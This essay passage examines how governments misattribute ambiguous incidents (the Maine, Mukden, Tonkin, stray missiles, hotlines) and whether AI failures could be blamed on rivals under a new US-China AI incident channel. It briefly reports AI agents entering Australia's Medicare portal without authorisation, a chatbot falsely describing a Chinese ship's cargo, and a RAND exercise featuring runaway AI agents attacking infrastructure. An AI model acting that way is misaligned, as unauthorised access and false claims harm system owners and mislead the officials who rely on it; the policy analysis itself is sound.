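Experimental evidence mostly suggests that these pressures lead to retaliation for mysterious cyberattacks less often than the worst cases imply. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans scenarios in which attacks came by different means but had comparable effects. Respondents were considerably less willing to support retaliation with force after a cyberattack than after a physical one.

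Schneider found similar restraint among more expert participants in her review of a series of wargames held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016. Players were cautious about using cyber weapons early in a crisis and rarely responded to cyberattacks with military force.

These results do not prove that ambiguity itself makes people cautious. Kreps and Schneider varied the means of attack, so their respondents may have held back because a cyberattack seemed less violent, regardless of any doubts about the attacker. Survey respondents and wargame players also make choices that cannot lose them an election or get anyone killed.

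Deaths seem to make a large difference to public support for retaliation. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed simulated news reports of attacks to people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Among the cyberattacks, only the deadly ones produced strong support.

The historical cases are compatible with this. Nobody died in the Solar Sunrise intrusions, and American officials watched the intruders for three weeks without striking Iraq. In the Gulf of Tonkin, officers believed torpedoes were heading for their ships and thought they had no time to wait for better evidence.

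### Listing the other explanations

Jervis proposed that governments assign some officials to look for evidence against the prevailing view, although he admitted that this would take resources from other work and cause more disagreement. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that one analyst can use alone, and described it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999).

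The analyst lists every reasonable explanation before favouring one, puts the explanations along the top of a table and the evidence down the side, and asks how well each item fits each explanation. For the Illinois pump, part of the table might look like this:

| Evidence | Hackers broke the pump | Contractor logged in, pump failed by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Russian address in the log | Fits | Fits if he was in Russia |
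| Contractor's username | Fits if stolen | Fits |
| Five months between log-in and failure | Fits poorly | Fits |
| No repeated switching in the log | Conflicts | Fits |

Heuer told analysts to give little weight to evidence that fits every explanation, such as the first two rows, and to prefer the explanation with the least evidence against it. The Illinois report relied heavily on the Russian address, which fit both explanations. The analyst should also check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that might be wrong.

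Tests of Heuer's method have been disappointing. Paul Lehner and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), asked a small group of people to work out why a gun turret had exploded on the battleship Iowa in 1989. The Navy had at first accused a sailor of causing the explosion deliberately, but later withdrew the accusation. The method made participants less likely to favour evidence for their first idea, but only those with no professional experience of analysis.

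In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who had learned it did not follow all its steps. The researchers found mixed evidence that it reduced bias, and signs that it could make judgements less consistent and less accurate.

One possible reason is that the table leaves out how likely each explanation was to begin with. An analyst who counts conflicting items may also treat two reports from the same source as separate evidence. The method also can't help if the right explanation is missing from the list, as it was when Hugging Face first investigated its intruder.

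## Honest error or pretext: the Maine, Mukden and how to tell

Bias and poor reporting can lead sincere officials to blame the wrong country, but some of those officials also gain from the mistake. A president who wants a war, or a captain who could lose his command over an accident, has reason to welcome the idea of an enemy attack. The same incident can therefore be both an honest error, as defenders call it, and a pretext, as critics do.

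The battleship Maine probably blew up by accident in 1898, but American naval officers concluded that a mine had sunk it. In 1931 Japanese officers set off an explosion near Mukden and blamed China. In several other cases, officials believed a claim at first and kept repeating it after the doubts were known.

### The explosion of the Maine

The United States sent the Maine to Havana in January 1898 to protect Americans during Cuba's war of independence from Spain. At 9:40 p.m. on 15 February, the ship's forward magazines exploded, killing 266 of the crew. Captain Charles Sigsbee ended his first telegram by asking that public opinion "be suspended until further report". The Navy's leading explosives expert suspected that a fire in a coal bunker had set off the ammunition. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Destruction of the U.S.S. Maine*, most Americans accepted that the explosion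 might have been an accident, although some newspapers immediately blamed Spain.

A naval court of inquiry under Captain William Sampson relied on divers who could see little and knew little about shipbuilding. They found the keel bent upwards into an inverted V. In late March the court concluded that a mine had exploded under the ship, but said it could not establish who was responsible.

The court's procedure was poor. Rickover (1976), in *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*, notes that Sigsbee, whose career was at stake, attended its sessions and questioned witnesses. The court did not call the Navy's chief engineer, who thought a magazine explosion was the cause. A Spanish inquiry blamed the coal. Cox (2018), in *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!*, recounts that the Spanish had found no cables for setting off a mine electrically, and that the water was so calm that the ship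 was unlikely to have struck a contact mine.

In 1911 Army engineers built a dam around the wreck of the Maine and pumped out the water. A second naval board then decided that the exploding magazine had bent the keel, which removed the first court's main physical evidence for a mine. But the board found a piece of the outer hull folded inwards further aft and concluded that a mine had exploded there. The agreement between the two inquiries is therefore weaker evidence of a mine than it appears, because the second rejected much of the first one's argument.

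Admiral Hyman Rickover asked two specialists in underwater explosions, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, to study the photographs from 1911. They thought that the folded plate was too smooth for a mine to have pushed it in, and that an internal explosion had blown it outwards before water rushing into the hole folded it back. They suggested that burning coal had heated shells in the next compartment. Fahey (2023), in *Why did the USS Maine explode?*, adds that only an eighth of an inch of steel separated the coal from the shells, and that nobody had inspected the bunker for almost 12 hours.

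*National Geographic* reopened the question for the centenary by commissioning a study that used computer simulations. *What Really Sank the Maine?* (Allen, 1998) published excerpts. According to *Remember the "MAINE"* (Jons, 2005), the study could not prove either theory but rated a mine as more probable than experts had previously thought. Jons, an engineer, disagreed with the study. He pointed out that the folded plate had come cleanly away from the structure above it and had torn under tension, like the skin of a burst balloon, whereas a mine would have crushed the plate into that structure. He also calculated that water moving at only five feet per second could have bent the plate back.

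This is good evidence of an internal explosion but not of a coal fire. Cox notes that members of both naval boards had experience of such fires and had ruled one out, and that the ship's coal may have been a kind that seldom ignites by itself. He still thinks most of the evidence points to an internal cause. Fahey is more confident, but he too admits there is no direct proof of a fire.

### What the explosion contributed to the war

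President William McKinley continued to negotiate with Spain over Cuba after the court's verdict while speeding up military preparations that had begun in January. On 11 April he asked Congress for permission to intervene. The House of Representatives approved by 311 votes to 6 and the Senate by 42 to 35. McKinley ordered a blockade of Cuba on 21 April, Spain declared war on 23 April, and Congress declared war two days later.

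Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine* calls the sinking a catalyst rather than the cause of the war. Spain and the United States were already at odds over Cuban independence, and Spanish policy had led to the deaths of more than 100,000 Cubans. Fahey thinks the loss of the ship probably made war inevitable. The timing partly supports him, since the demand for action became overwhelming only after the court announced that there was a mine. But nobody can know whether the quarrel over Cuba would eventually have led to war anyway.

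The Navy had reasons to prefer a mine as the explanation. A finding of accident would have exposed a dangerous design, with coal stored beside ammunition, and might have hurt recruitment and funding. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the Navy, complained that people who suggested an accident were taking "the Spanish side". But Sampson's court did not accuse Spain, as officers trying to start a war might have done. It more likely made an honest mistake under pressure, and people who already wanted to intervene used it.

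### Mukden, 1931

On the night of 18 September 1931, a Japanese lieutenant set off a small charge beside a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, now Shenyang, in north-eastern China. It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. The Japanese army blamed Chinese saboteurs, attacked the local garrison and went on to occupy all of Manchuria. Two staff officers, Seishirō Itagaki and Kanji Ishiwara, had planned the explosion to justify the invasion.

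The Mukden plotters did not have the approval of the cabinet in Tokyo, which tried to limit the fighting but could not control the army. A minister who repeated their accusation in the first few days may therefore have been honestly mistaken, even though the plotters were lying.

China appealed to the League of Nations, which appointed a five-member commission under a British politician, the Earl of Lytton. By the time the commissioners reached Manchuria in spring 1932, Japan had set up a puppet state there. That autumn they reported that the army's actions on the night of the explosion were not legitimate self-defence. But they did not accuse the Japanese of planting the charge, and they allowed that officers on the spot might have thought they were defending themselves. The commission could reject Japan's excuse without settling who had caused the explosion, because the damage was too slight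 to justify an invasion. Japan left the League after it adopted the report in 1933. Participants described the plot only after the Second World War.

### Four tests

Four questions can help to distinguish an honest error from a pretext.

**Had the government already planned its response?** Armed forces prepare for many wars that their governments do not want. The political scientist Dan Reiter points out that the United States was still revising plans for a war with Canada in the 1930s. A war plan is stronger evidence of a pretext if officials were already looking for an occasion to use it, and much stronger if the incident was part of the plan, as at Mukden.

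**Did the government know of doubts before it acted?** Someone in government will doubt almost any decision, so the test is whether the doubts reached the people deciding and how they responded. Asking for more evidence suggests that a leader wants the truth. A leader who knows of serious doubts but tells the public there are none is misleading them about the evidence, even if he believes the accusation.

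**Did the government allow an independent inquiry?** An honest government has less to fear from one, but may refuse in order to protect military secrets. The Americans would not let Spanish investigators examine the Maine, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. They may have relented later, since Rickover's book includes a photograph of Spanish divers inspecting the wreck. A dishonest government may also allow an inquiry. Japan accepted the Lytton commission, but its army kept Manchuria while the commissioners worked.

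**Did the government correct the error in public?** This is the weakest test of what leaders originally believed, because people who made an honest mistake may also be too embarrassed to admit it. A correction may also come from later officials, as the NSA's did over the Gulf of Tonkin.

| Case | Response already planned? | Doubts known before acting? | Independent inquiry? | Public correction? |
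|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Partly: military preparations since January | Yes | Limited at best | Uncertain: Navy published Rickover's study in 1976, but the cause is still in dispute |
| Mukden | Yes, including the explosion | Plotters knew the truth; cabinet uncertain | Yes, after the invasion | No: Japan left the League |
| Gulf of Tonkin | Partly: a draft resolution | Yes | Not before the strikes | Yes, after 41 years |
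| Flight 007 (charge of deliberate murder) | Uncertain | Yes, before Reagan's speech | Yes, but Moscow hid the recorders | No |
| Yinhe | Uncertain | Uncertain: intelligence still secret | Yes, a joint search | Partly: signed report, no apology |

The answers should not be added up into a score. One fact, that the plotters caused the explosion themselves, makes Mukden the clearest pretext in the table, but an observer in 1931 did not know it. The Japanese government of the time would even have passed the third test. The table is more useful for Tonkin and Flight 007, where it separates the original mistake from the later decision to hide or ignore the doubts.

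### Do leaders deceive their publics into war?

Political scientists disagree about how often elected leaders use deception to win support for a war. Schuessler (2010), in *The Deception Dividend*, argues that leaders are tempted to do so when they think a war is necessary but cannot promise an easy victory. Because they might lose an open debate, they try to blame the adversary for the hostilities. An ambiguous incident helps them present a war they chose as one that someone else started. Schuessler's later book, *Deceit on the Road to War*, distinguishes this blame-shifting from overselling, in which leaders exaggerate a threat that is not imminent.

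According to the Cato Institute's *Why US Leaders Deceive Their Own People*, John Mearsheimer similarly argues that democratic leaders have a strong incentive to inflate threats because they depend on public support, especially in wars of choice.

Reiter thinks the same dependence discourages deception, because the press, opposition parties and professional officials are likely to expose a lie, and voters will then punish the leader. The two sides argued over President Franklin Roosevelt's conduct in 1941 in *Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), an exchange between historians and political scientists.

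In September 1941, Roosevelt used an ambiguous incident to announce that the Navy would shoot on sight. A German submarine had fired torpedoes at the American destroyer Greer, but Roosevelt did not tell the public that the Greer had been tracking the submarine and reporting its position to the British. Reiter accepts that Roosevelt exaggerated German hostility but says he soon retracted the exaggeration. Reiter also lists five other naval incidents that year that Roosevelt did not use to inflame opinion, and argues that the public broadly understood the policy anyway. In a poll that July, 51% wanted the Navy to escort ships carrying war materials to Britain, and 39% did not.

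The historian Marc Trachtenberg replies that leaders who fear exposure can tell fewer people. In January 1941 American and British officers began secret talks on fighting a war together, while the Roosevelt administration was assuring Congress that its aid to Britain would keep the country out of the war. Admiral Harold Stark later told a congressional committee that he had arranged the talks on his own initiative. Historians did not learn that Roosevelt had authorised the talks until Britain opened its records in 1972.

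Reiter's argument therefore depends on how quickly the truth comes out. If exposure would harm a leader ten times as much as a lie would benefit him, he still gains on average by lying when the chance of being caught in time is below 10%. The NSA's study of Tonkin became public more than three decades after Johnson's death, so the prospect of its release could hardly have deterred him.

But Reiter's argument is stronger against inventing an attack than against overstating the evidence for one. Someone who stages an explosion needs accomplices and has no excuse if they talk, whereas a president who turns "probably" into "certainly" can claim good faith. This may help explain why the American cases in the table involve exaggerated certainty more than fabrication. The cases can't show how common either practice is, because there is no record of the lies leaders decided not to tell. Schuessler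 himself says it is too early to conclude that democracies deceive more than autocracies.

### When the same person believes and benefits

Most of what a leader does after an incident does not show whether he believes his accusation, because he would condemn the enemy, ask for more powers and order a response either way. Showing that he gained from the accusation does not settle the question either, because people often accept a conclusion on less evidence when they want it to be true.

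Private remarks are better evidence than speeches, but some leaders leave few of them. Roosevelt hid his thinking even from close advisers, so Trachtenberg argues that the lack of a document proving Roosevelt's intentions means little and that historians have to rely more on indirect reasoning. He is right that a secretive president would leave little evidence of a plot, but so would a president who had no plot. If historians excuse the missing document and treat every provocative act as part of a plan, they may never find anything that counts against their theory.

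One way to tell honest error from pretext is to look at incidents the leader chose not to exploit. The five naval incidents Reiter cites are good evidence that Roosevelt was not trying to inflame opinion at every opportunity, although he might have been waiting for a better one. Johnson also held back in September 1964, when two more destroyers reported an attack. This is weaker evidence that he was sincere in August, because Congress had already given him the resolution he wanted.

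What people do before they have had time to calculate can also show what they believed. Sigsbee wrote in 1912 that he had suspected an external explosion from the beginning. By then he had good reason to say so, since an accident would have reflected badly on him. But Rickover records that Sigsbee's first order on reaching the deck of the Maine was to post sentries against boarders. He gave it within minutes, on a sinking ship, and it would have made little sense unless he thought the enemy was coming.

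## What kept ambiguous incidents from escalating

A government that suspects an attack can still wait for better evidence or decide not to retaliate. Three times since the Cold War, a stray or unidentified rocket has alarmed a nuclear-armed state or alliance, and no one fired back. These incidents involved a Norwegian research rocket in 1995, an Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022, and a missile that killed two people in Poland the same year.

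Governments have also set up hotlines and agreements to prevent such misreadings. The newest is a channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Hotlines did little to resolve the three rocket incidents, but some older arrangements have helped at other times.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was bigger than their earlier rockets and climbed to more than 1,400 kilometres. The crew of a Russian early warning radar on the Kola peninsula thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Russian planners feared that a single warhead exploding high above the country could blind their radars before a larger attack, so even one missile could seem like the start of an attack, though Petrov's false alarm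 of 1983 had involved five.

Norway's foreign ministry had told Russia about the launch in December and given a range of possible dates. The notice arrived in Moscow but never reached the radar crews. They reported the rocket to their superiors, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Within minutes Russian officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

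Accounts of how close this came to war rely heavily on that remark and on later interviews. Some Russians thought Yeltsin was trying to distract attention from his war in Chechnya, which was going badly. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm was as serious as popular accounts suggest. No public evidence shows that anyone advised Yeltsin to launch. He also had good reasons to doubt an attack, since relations with Washington were fairly friendly and Russia's satellites had detected no launches from American missile fields.

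In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early warning data, but it never opened.

### India's stray missile, 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile from near Sirsa in northern India. It flew towards an Indian test range, then turned and crossed into Pakistan. About seven minutes after launch, it crashed near the town of Mian Channu, more than 100 kilometres inside the border. It had no live warhead and killed nobody, although Pakistani officials said it had endangered airliners.

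Senior officers in the Indian and Pakistani armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not warned it of the launch. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on the evening of 10 March and asked India to explain. India admitted the launch only on 11 March, two days after it happened, and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. A 2005 agreement requires each country to notify the other before testing a ballistic missile, but it does not cover cruise missiles or accidents.

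Pakistan's restraint was sensible on the evidence it had. The missile was alone, did not explode and hit nothing of military value, and a ceasefire in Kashmir had largely held for a year. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. If so, Pakistani officers prevented an exchange of missiles by asking how well the evidence fitted an attack. They might have judged the same missile differently in February 2019, when the two air forces were bombing each other's territory.

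Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry, and India refused. In August 2022 India dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures, but Pakistan called this inadequate and repeated its request. In a later court case, the air force said the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in. A crew's mistake is a believable explanation and more specific than a "technical malfunction", but Pakistan could not verify it. A joint inquiry could have let its experts try, although India had an understandable reason to keep them away from one of its best missiles.

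### The missile in Przewodów, 2022

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, an explosion killed two people at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing a senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia and called the strike an attack on collective security. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

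The Polish foreign ministry said that a "Russian-made" missile had killed the two people, and summoned the Russian ambassador. The missile's origin was weak evidence against Russia, because Ukraine was also defending itself with Soviet-designed missiles. President Andrzej Duda was more careful and said there was no conclusive evidence of who had fired it. Poland put some military units on higher alert but did not retaliate.

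Within hours President Biden said the missile was unlikely to have come from Russia, given its path. The next day Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had gone astray. Stoltenberg added that Russia was ultimately responsible because it had attacked Ukraine. The Associated Press withdrew its story, which had rested on one anonymous source, and dismissed a reporter.

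Zelensky at first had "no doubt" that the missile was not Ukrainian, but soon said that nobody could be certain, and Poland allowed Ukrainian experts to visit the site. Each side had an interest in its own version, since Ukraine would have gained from a stronger NATO response and NATO's members wanted to stay out of the war. But the allies also had evidence from radar and wreckage. In 2023 the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that Polish investigators had also concluded that the missile was Ukrainian.

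The allies reached this conclusion without Moscow's help. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said his staff had tried and failed to connect him with his Russian counterpart. American and Russian officers also had a special line for avoiding clashes over Ukraine, but Reuters reported that they had not used it for this incident.

### Hotlines and the 1971 agreement

A hotline can look successful because the leaders who use it already want to avoid a war. Better evidence of success would be a message that gave someone important information in time to affect a decision, or an arrangement that officials kept using while relations were bad.

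In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, American officials had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The hotline used a pair of teleprinters because written messages gave translators and leaders time to think.

President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages on the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Both wanted to keep out of the fighting, so most of these messages are weak evidence that the hotline mattered. Johnson's message about the Liberty, an American intelligence ship, is stronger evidence. Israeli forces attacked the ship on 8 June, apparently by mistake, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Soviet officers could have mistaken the aircraft for an American intervention on Israel's side. Johnson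 told Kosygin that the planes were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

In 1971 the two governments agreed to warn each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and of any unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems. Both requirements applied only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. The governments also agreed to give each other advance notice of missile tests aimed beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

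The duty to warn depended on one side's judgement of how dangerous its own mistake had been. In November 1979, simulated data on an American warning computer showed a large Soviet attack, and fighters took off before officers established that the attack was not real. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, later complained in a message to President Jimmy Carter. American officials, who did not think there had been a real danger, rejected the complaint. Moscow is also not known to have sent Washington any message during Petrov's alarm or the flight of the Norwegian rocket. An officer with a few minutes to check his own sensors may have no time to contact the other side, and his superiors have little wish to disclose the failure afterwards.

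### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships and aircraft had harassed each other throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. On 25 May 1972 the two navies' leaders signed an agreement with specific rules:

- Ships must stay clear of each other's formations, and ships watching another navy must keep a safe distance.
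- Crews must not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side.
- Commanders use agreed signals to show what they are about to do, and give several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping or aircraft.
- Naval attachés pass on complaints, and delegations from the two navies meet every year to review them.

Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article. By commonly cited American counts, serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about 40 in the year to June 1983. Better relations in the early 1970s may explain some of the fall. But the navies still held their yearly reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of Flight 007, when political leaders were barely speaking. This is good evidence that the agreement had a practical effect.

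The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement worked best against recklessness. A captain who kept his guns pointed away from a Soviet ship gave its crew one less reason to expect an attack, even if the two crews distrusted each other. Naval officers also had a personal interest in avoiding collisions, and could discuss complaints without involving their countries' leaders. The agreement could not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters claimed by the Soviet Union. American commanders also complained that Soviet ships broke the rules while both navies were searching for the wreckage of Flight 007.

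### Unanswered calls to Beijing

In 1998 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on safety at sea, and they set up a hotline between their presidents. On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For hours, nobody would take calls from the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after Prueher delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death.

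The American and Chinese defence ministries opened their own telephone line in 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the shootdown had not created the right atmosphere. American officials called the balloon a spying device, while China said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon later said the balloon had not collected intelligence over the United States. By refusing the call, China gave up a chance to explain the balloon, though a conversation might not have settled its purpose.

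Neither incident led to fighting, so both governments had found other ways to stay calm. The lines failed because Chinese officials did not want to talk before their leaders had settled on a position, or wanted to show displeasure by refusing, so better equipment would not have helped. Charter 97's *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025) reports that in late 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced new military channels "to de-conflict and de-escalate". Officials on either side could still refuse to answer.

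### The AI incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that American officials wanted a specialised forum on AI and national security, whereas Chinese officials saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship. Later that year Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two countries had gone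 more than two years without an official dialogue.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks again. Two economic officials, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, lead the new dialogue. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News counts their September meeting in the United States as the first round. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentence the next day with "AI" in place of "SI", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

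"SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The difference in wording is probably harmless as long as both governments know this. But many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than people, and an official who read the American text that way could argue that no qualifying incident has ever happened.

There is also a broader disagreement about what such a channel is for. On 28 September a journalist suggested to China's Foreign Ministry that the arrangement followed the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and warnings, while China had long argued for wider international rules. According to Sputnik, spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI but that China was willing to keep talking to the United States. These positions are compatible, because two countries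 can warn each other about accidents without agreeing on how the world should regulate AI.

The announcement did not define "incident". InfoCom, a Greek technology outlet, noted that the White House gave no starting date and did not say what information the two sides would share. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

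### What would trigger a notice

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* proposed different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and said both countries' leaders should learn quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

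The OpenAI agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal would have met Triolo's trigger, but it did too little damage to meet Chan's. Triolo's trigger is better suited to preventing misattribution, since a quiet intrusion into a government system can look like spying long before it hurts anyone. But it would produce many more notices, and officials who receive dozens of trivial ones may stop reading them carefully. Neither trigger would have covered the chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship's cargo, because that error happened inside the American military and China had nothing to detect.

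A government can only report incidents it knows about. Triolo said that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the Medicare intrusion. If the agent had entered a Chinese government portal, American officials could not have told Beijing anything useful during that time.

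Silence on the line could then make matters worse. Suppose China thinks there is a 10% chance that an intrusion is a deliberate American attack. It expects Washington to send a notice after 80% of accidents, and a false one after 20% of attacks. A notice would then lower its suspicion to about 3%, but silence would raise it to 31%. If American companies are so slow to detect or report accidents that Washington can send notices after only 20% of them, China's suspicion should stay at 10% when no notice comes. A Chinese official who did not know about these delays would wrongly raise it to 31%.

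The calculation also shows that a notice can be useful without being fully trustworthy, as long as a government is more likely to send one after an accident than after an attack. The sender could make a notice more persuasive by including details the victim can check, such as when the agent visited and which files it copied. But these details may reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two countries protected sensitive information.

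Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum that draws on the maritime talks set up in 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. The maritime talks are an awkward precedent, because Prueher's calls still went unanswered in 2001 and China suspended the talks in 2022 over an American politician's visit to Taiwan. But the talks resumed in 2024, and the yearly naval reviews with the Soviet Union also support the case for regular meetings. Technical staff who already know each other may also be able to discuss a stray agent before their leaders have accused anyone.

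### What the November talks produced

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must stay under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

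Trump said he and Xi favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a journalist asked what these would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech site iDNES.cz. At the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. An incident channel between two countries is still possible, but a president who dislikes AI regulation may be reluctant to impose the domestic reporting rules it needs.

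The most specific result concerned the military use of AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in the Straits Times, quotes him as saying this applied to "any military decisions" and, later in the interview, to any "major military operation". The second wording would leave many smaller decisions to machines. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. On 28 November Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

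None of these accounts of the summit gives a starting date for the incident channel, defines an incident or names an office that would answer. The two governments may have left these details to the officials' own dialogue, whose next round United Daily News expected on 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result from that round, if it took place.

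## Whether an AI failure would be blamed on a rival

For a government to blame a rival for an AI failure and act on that belief, five things would have to happen:

- The failure leaves evidence that would also fit an attack.
- The company that built the system cannot or will not identify it as the cause.
- The government already expects hostility from the rival.
- Officials announce who is to blame before anyone has investigated properly.
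- The government responds in a way that is hard to reverse.

No publicly known AI failure has met all five conditions. In 2026 OpenAI's agents left traces that looked like the work of skilled intruders, and OpenAI overlooked some of them for months, but no government publicly accused another. The chatbot's false claim about a Chinese ship came closer to causing a dangerous response, but in that case the AI misled the accuser and had not caused any damage itself. The last three conditions have occurred in cases without AI. In the Gulf of Tonkin incident, officials who already expected an attack launched air strikes about a day after the first reports.

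All five steps are unlikely to occur in any one case. If each step had a 40% chance given the steps before it, only about one failure in a hundred would lead to a harmful response against a rival. But across a hundred separate failures, there would be a 64% chance of at least one such response. The risk would also be much higher in a crisis, when officials suspect the rival more readily, accuse it sooner and are more likely to have forces in place.

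### An attack or a reckless programme

A government might accuse its rival of attacking, or of running its AI programme so carelessly that a dangerous system got loose. The United States could make either accusation against China if an agent built by a Chinese company shut down an American port.

| | China attacked the port | China's programme was reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Someone acting for the state chose the target or knowingly released the agent | The company tested the agent without proper isolation, ignored alerts or hid the escape |
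| Likely response | Retaliation or sanctions | Demands for inspections, compensation and safer testing |
| Help from China | Unlikely | Needed to stop the agent |

A state accused of an attack may only have been reckless, as with Flight 007. If American officials mistook recklessness for an attack, they might retaliate against the people best able to shut the AI agent down.

The model's nationality would prove neither charge, because anyone can download many Chinese models.

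### RAND's exercise

The American research institute RAND has tested how officials might reason about a disaster of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. One run had 11 analysts and one official, while another had only officials.

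Participants played the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on national security. In the opening scene, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

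In every run, the players' preferred response depended on who they thought was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move quickly to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a runaway AI, they wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

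The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action. But they found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. A government could take these steps while still investigating. The players wanted better ways to trace an agent's owner and to tell an accident from an attack. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance.

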